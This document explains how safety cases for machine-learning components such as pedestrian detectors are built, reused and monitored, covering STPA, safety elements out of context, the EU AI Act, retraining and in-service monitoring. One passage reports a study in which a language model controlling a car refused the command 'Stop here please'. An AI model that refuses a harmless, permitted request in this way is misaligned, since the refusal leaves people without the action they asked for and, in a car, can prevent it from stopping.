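Some safety engineers object to arguing about a component separately. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is an emergent property, which arises from the interactions between the parts of a system, including the people, and cannot be established by examining the parts one at a time. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely cause is that sensors in the legs produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, which the software mistook for touchdown, and it shut off the engines high above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could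 produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements, so the spacecraft could crash without any part breaking.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), therefore starts from control actions. For a braking system, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to brake, not to brake, to brake too late or to stop braking too soon. They then look for anything in the system that could lead to one of these dangerous cases, and consider a detector's recall only if it helps explain one.

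Defenders of component safety cases agree with more of this than the dispute suggests. Nobody in this debate claims that a pedestrian detector is safe on its own, and Imrie and colleagues stress that, under AMLAS, an argument about a component is meaningful only in the context of its system.

They differ over whether engineers can write down the relevant interactions in advance. A modular safety case works only if they can, because the detector's team states its assumptions about speed, brakes and radar, and the vehicle's team uses the result without repeating the work. Leveson's view is that accidents mostly come from interactions that nobody thought to write down. The Tempe crash, where a change of label erased an object's history, seems to be an example.

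SMIRK partly supports both sides. The tests of the complete system missed the problem with the road worker, but it appears in the component results. If the team had not also examined the model and its cage separately, it would have had 25 passes and no reason for doubt. However, the component results do not show that one rejection can disable the brakes for the rest of the approach. Finding that requires tracing the output through the rest of the software, as an analyst would in STPA. The component evidence is therefore necessary, but deciding whether it is sufficient requires an analysis of the system.

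Leveson has also criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. This applies equally to safety cases for whole systems and for components. Bloomfield and colleagues try to counter this bias by having reviewers build a case against the claim. For SMIRK, such a reviewer might have asked which group loses most from the safety cage. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that turning the remaining doubts into a level of confidence is still a research topic, and that in many cases it is a matter of judgement.

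The two views differ in practice when something outside the component changes. Suppose a manufacturer replaces SMIRK's radar with one that reports pedestrians half a second later. Every figure in the detector's safety case stays the same, but at 70 km/h the car begins to brake almost 10 metres closer to the pedestrian. A modular argument reveals this only if someone recorded the radar's timing as an assumption and someone else checks the new radar against it.

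## Reusing, buying and updating components

A supplier who wants to sell one pedestrian detector to several car makers can't check it against each car's radar, because some of those cars don't exist yet. ISO 26262 allows for this with the safety element out of context (SEooC), a component whose developers assume the requirements and surrounding design that a vehicle manufacturer would otherwise give them.

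Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. The supplier writes down the safety requirements it assumes, with their ASILs, and the design it assumes for the rest of the system. It then develops the component as if these assumptions were true. When a manufacturer buys the component, its engineers compare the assumed requirements with those from their own hazard analysis and check every assumption about the design. If an assumption does not hold, they analyse the impact. According to Embitel, an engineering company, they can then accept the difference, change the vehicle's design or safety concept, or change the component.

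The assumptions reach the manufacturer in a safety manual. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) separates assumptions of use, such as the ASIL and the timing, from assumptions of environment, such as interfaces and electrical limits. Besides comparing documents, the buyer must verify that the component runs correctly on the target hardware and test it in its new surroundings, according to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) also has a clause on elements out of context.

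### One component in two wheel loaders

Šljivo and colleagues try the procedure on conventional software for a wheel loader, a construction machine with a large bucket. The software moves the loader's lifting arm to a stored position, and they fit it to two machines. The larger one works on closed construction sites and takes about 10 seconds to raise its arm. The smaller one often works elsewhere, for example for public services, and raises its arm twice as fast.

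The assumptions are written as contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. Strong contracts must hold in every machine, while weak contracts need to hold only in some. One strong contract covers a timer that stops the arm if a movement takes too long, because the delay may mean that flammable hydraulic oil is leaking. Whoever installs the software must set the timer to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's raising time. That means a setting of 10 to 12 seconds in the large machine and 5 to 6 in the small one. Although the software is identical in both, using the large machine's setting in the small one would let a leak continue for at least four seconds longer.

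A weak contract guarantees the arm's stopping position to within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics to 0.01 and the software's command to 0.01. This accuracy matters in the small loader, which does precise work near other people, so its designers pay for a better angle sensor. In the large loader, the same requirement drops from ASIL B to QM, and nobody needs the evidence for it.

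The large loader's argument also leaves out the requirement behind the timer, though it keeps the timer's contract. Šljivo and colleagues do not explain the omission. Engineers who drop an assumed requirement should record their reason, so that later readers know they dropped it deliberately.

### What the supplier of a trained model has to add

The loader's contracts work because engineers can measure seconds and radians. The supplier of a trained detector can specify the processor and the image format just as exactly, but those specifications don't determine whether the detector finds people. Šljivo and colleagues recommend that a guarantee based on test results include the test conditions among its assumptions. For a trained model, this makes almost every property of the test images an assumption.

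The safety manual for a pedestrian detector would need at least the following information, shown here with invented entries:

| Information | Example | Use to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Input ranges | Camera 1.9 to 2.1 metres above the road, 60-degree lens, 30 frames a second | Compare with the vehicle's design |
| Origin of the training data | Cities, seasons, camera models, labelling rules, source of any starting weights | Look for people and scenes that are missing |
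| Known weak conditions | Recall of 71 percent for crouching people, 97 percent for standing people | Restrict the use or add another sensor |
| Correlation of errors | Lengths of runs of misses in each condition, and results for every test image | Calculate the risk for a whole approach, and compare with a second detector |

Suppliers have commercial reasons to withhold some of this information. Training data may be a trade secret, and a list of conditions in which the detector performs poorly could put buyers off. Buyers who cannot see the training data can still test the detector on their own images, but they have to guess which gaps to look for.

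Error correlation is the hardest entry to supply, because whether two detectors fail together depends on both of them, and the supplier of one has usually never seen the other. The buyer needs the first detector's result for each image, not just a summary such as "97 percent recall", so that it can run the second detector on the same images and count how often both miss the same person.

### A detector at the wrong height

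Suppose a supplier develops a detector for a delivery van with its camera 2 metres above the road, and a manufacturer fits it to a car at 1.3 metres. The software estimates a pedestrian's distance from the point where her feet touch the ground. On a flat road, with a level camera, the distance is

*d* = *f* × *h* / *y*,

where *h* is the camera's height, *y* is how far her feet appear below the horizon in the image, and *f* is the focal length of the lens (*y* and *f* are both in pixels). If the software still uses 2 metres for *h*, it multiplies every distance by 2/1.3, or about 1.54. It reports a pedestrian 50 metres away as being 77 metres away.

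As in the pedestrian-crossing example, a car travelling at 72 km/h on a dry road needs 50 metres to stop. This car reacts when the software reports that the pedestrian is 50 metres away, but she is actually only 32.5 metres away, so the car hits her at about 48 km/h. The detector still has perfect recall because it found her in every frame.

Correcting the height setting removes this error, but the model was still trained on images taken at 2 metres. From a lower camera, objects in the foreground hide more of what is behind them. If a child 1.2 metres tall stands two metres behind a car bonnet that is 1 metre high and 10 metres from the camera, the top 40 cm of the child is visible to the van's camera, but only the top 26 cm is visible to the car's. The training images would contain fewer people hidden to that extent. The same doubt applies to the truck weights in the stop-sign example. The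 manufacturer therefore needs to test the model on images taken from 1.3 metres, and perhaps retrain it, before claiming anything about recall in its car. Alternatively, it could mount the camera higher.

If the safety manual gives the height range, an engineer will find the mismatch by comparing it with a drawing. Both companies can complete their checks without finding the mismatch if the manual specifies only "a forward-facing camera with 1,920 pixels per line".

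### Models made for no particular use

The maker of the van's detector expected it to be used in a vehicle, but companies that make general-purpose models, such as large language models (LLMs), know neither the hazard nor the ODD of a system that someone may later build around the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) calls safety work on the model itself "upstream" and assessment in the context of use "downstream". *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) points out that established assurance methods are specific to a context and may not cover the complex way in which such models are developed. A buyer usually cannot inspect the training data or influence the training, so it could fill in little of the table above.

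Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested what happens when a car takes orders through such a model. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, used Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's speech into text, passes it to an LLM and runs the driving command that the LLM selects. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, in a test setup without a moving car:

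| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Same action as simple keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17.5 s | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

At 72 km/h, a car covers 37 metres in the shortest mean delay and 2.1 kilometres in 105 seconds. Faster models would remove only part of the delay, because converting speech to text took at least 1.2 seconds on average, during which the car travels 24 metres.

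Feakins and colleagues stress that the last column does not measure correctness. The keyword rules turn "Please speed up" into a change to the left lane, and all four models chose the same action. The researchers also spoke every command again for each model, so the models received different text. When they told the car to slow down and move to the right lane, one transcription was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 still ordered a change to the left lane. A few lines of conventional code to reject empty input would have prevented this.

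GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" by apologizing that it could not assist. Feakins and colleagues class this as a failure of value alignment, which ISO/PAS 8800 defines as agreement with human values and with the intent of the system. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. A needless refusal does little harm in a chat, but it can keep a car from stopping. The model's maker could hardly have rated the severity of that error without knowing that the model would be used in a car.

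The other three models did stop, but seeing no refusals in 30 commands is compatible with a refusal rate of almost 10 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four. Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures can happen and make no claim about how often. The claims about fine-tuning and monitoring in their safety argument remain incomplete, because consistent errors mean that a buyer would have to fine-tune the model for its task, and it is unclear how a monitor would work.

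*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a general-purpose model on data for one task may also make another safeguard, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, less robust. A team that relies on such detection has to test it again after fine-tuning. If the model runs on its maker's servers, the buyer should also have a contract that keeps the model version fixed, since a new version could behave differently even if nothing in the car has changed.

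### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes part of this exchange of information compulsory. The provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The duty does not apply to suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25 also protects trade secrets and does not list technical details, so an agreement could comply and still omit the camera's height.

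A buyer can itself become the provider, for example by changing the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider can therefore avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use, leaving the buyer with a provider's duties but no right to this help. Makers of general-purpose models do have other duties under the Act. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) mentions proportionate transparency measures. The paper also discusses requiring them to specify how far a buyer can modify a model before the maker's safety margins no longer cover it, which would resemble the stated limits of an SEooC.

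The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 25 does not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Future versions of those rules need only take account of the Act's technical requirements, which do not include Article 25. But Annex III covers safety components for managing road traffic, so a supplier who sells the same pedestrian detector for cars and for traffic lights may need the written agreement only for the traffic lights.

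### Assumptions that software can check

People who release software every week may not have time to compare safety manuals by hand. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence) proposes recording safety properties in a form that the release software can read. Each "formal safety assertion" contains a property, a description, a metric, its value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the component, so an assertion about one version of a model can't be mistaken for an assertion about another. If the van detector's context said "camera height 1.9 to 2.1 metres", the software could immediately reject a car whose camera is at 1.3 metres.

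Zhao defines three operations on these assertions. Propagation calculates a new value when a component changes, aggregation combines the values of parallel components, and dependency makes one assertion valid only if others hold. After a change, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on the changed component.

The case study is a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents that have a factual accuracy of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. Propagation gives the new collection an accuracy of

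(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

Some weeks after release, the share of wrong answers in a sample of 1,000 rises from 2 to 5 percent. The software sends an alert because the share is above 3 percent, and it restores the previous version of the chatbot because the share is also above 4 percent.

These numbers are illustrative. Zhao calls the study a proof of concept and does not measure whether the method makes real systems safer. Some of the rules are less cautious than they look. The average of 0.92 gives every document the same weight, but if 60 percent of questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is only 0.86. For two models that vote, Zhao suggests using the lower of their robustness scores, 0.8 and 0.6, as a conservative value. But if the models fail on different inputs, both are right on as few as 40 percent of inputs,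 and on the rest there is no majority for the right answer.

Restoring the old version may not help either. Zhao attributes the extra errors to users asking about topics that the documents cover poorly, and the old version would receive the same questions. Automatic checks are safest for simple comparisons, such as whether the camera's height is within a range. A rule that calculates a new safety figure needs its own proof or test.

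### Which parts of the argument survive retraining

A retrained model is a new component, even if its name and interface stay the same. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. Current practice therefore requires developers to repeat all of AMLAS and write a new safety case. The paper proposes "transfer assurance", in which the effort depends on the size of the change. The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers can freeze some layers of a network and retrain the others.

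The process begins when a monitor detects a change or a developer wants to improve the model. People then assess how the change affects the safety case. Picardi and colleagues do not expect to automate this judgement. Sometimes restricting where the system operates is enough. If the model needs retraining, the team plans the training and the new safety work together, so that a narrow change to the model leaves more of the old evidence valid.

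Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to repeat the evidence about old data and frozen layers, but they acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for assuring a model in part. The table below applies their idea to a pedestrian detector that developers retrain with added images of road workers, while the car and its ODD stay the same. The table's stages come from AMLAS, and its entries are suggestions that go beyond the paper.

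| Stage | What survives | What the team must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | Allocated requirements and system description | Check that nothing else in the car has changed |
| ML requirements | Existing targets | Add a target for road workers if they had none |
| Data | Records of how people collected and labelled the old images | Justify the new images and labels, and the mix of old and new |
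| Model learning | Reasons for choosing this type of network | Record the new training and compare candidate models |
| Verification | Test plan, and old test images that nobody has used for training | Run all tests on the new model, and add new images of road workers |
| Deployment | Description of the interfaces | Repeat the tests on the car's computer and in the complete system |

Freezing layers saves less safety work than it might seem to. The frozen layers turn an image into the same intermediate numbers as before, but the retrained layers may process those numbers differently, so any output can change. Suppose the old model missed 400 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test and the new one misses 380. The new model may find 170 of those 400 but miss 150 people whom the old model found. If most of those 150 are children, the car may have become more dangerous even though the model's recall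 improved.

Rerunning stored tests takes little effort because a computer can do it overnight. Collecting new test images and repeating drives in the complete car take much more, so a hurried team will want to skip them. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 puts retraining under the same heading as re-validation, re-approval and redeployment, and has a separate clause on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument.

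### Monitoring inherited assumptions in service

An assumption can also become false while the model stays the same, for example when a school opens beside a quiet road. Picardi and colleagues propose searching the finished safety case for assumptions and context whose failure would invalidate it, and building monitors for them. A speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that detects other voices. If a sign detector works only up to a certain density of fog, a moisture sensor can warn when the air is too damp.

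Monitors can also depend on assumptions. Picardi and colleagues suggest that a car whose GPS places it on a British motorway can treat any detected 30 mph sign as a false detection. This check fails if roadworks bring a temporary 30 mph limit, or if the GPS fails to distinguish the motorway from the road beside it, as in the hands-off driving example.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this kind of monitoring. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

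In their safety case, Picardi and colleagues accept an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87, assuming that the vehicle encounters the object once every 10 hours. If accuracy here means the share of these objects that the classifier recognises, it fails to recognise 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.013 objects per hour, or about one every 77 hours. They propose counting how often the classifier reports the object, but they don't set a threshold.

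Suppose the risk becomes unacceptable when encounters double, and that 100 cars each drive for an hour a day. The fleet reports an average of 8.7 objects a day if encounters occur at the rate originally assumed, and 17.4 if they double. If encounters are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that occur at a steady average rate. With an alarm at 18 reports a day, false alarms occur about once every nine months. If encounters double, the alarm goes off on 47 percent of days, so the team will typically know within two or three days. A single car would take most of a year to collect the same evidence, so the manufacturer has to pool data from the whole fleet.

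This indicator can miss a failure because it relies on the classifier it is meant to check. Suppose a new version of the object doubles the number of encounters, and the classifier recognises only 43.5 percent of old and new versions combined, down from 87 percent. The fleet still reports 8.7 encounters a day, while wrong classifications rise from 1.3 a day to 11.3. The team needs a second source, such as radar or human review of a random sample of recordings. Picardi and colleagues also recommend counting events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops and handovers of control to the driver.

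*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes logging violations in operation and using them to refine the model or its safety specification. When the component is bought, this feedback has to pass between companies, because the manufacturer has the data from the road and the supplier knows what the training images contained. The purchase contract should state who monitors each assumption and who has to report a violation. If one manufacturer finds that a detector misses road workers, any others that bought the same detector need to know too.
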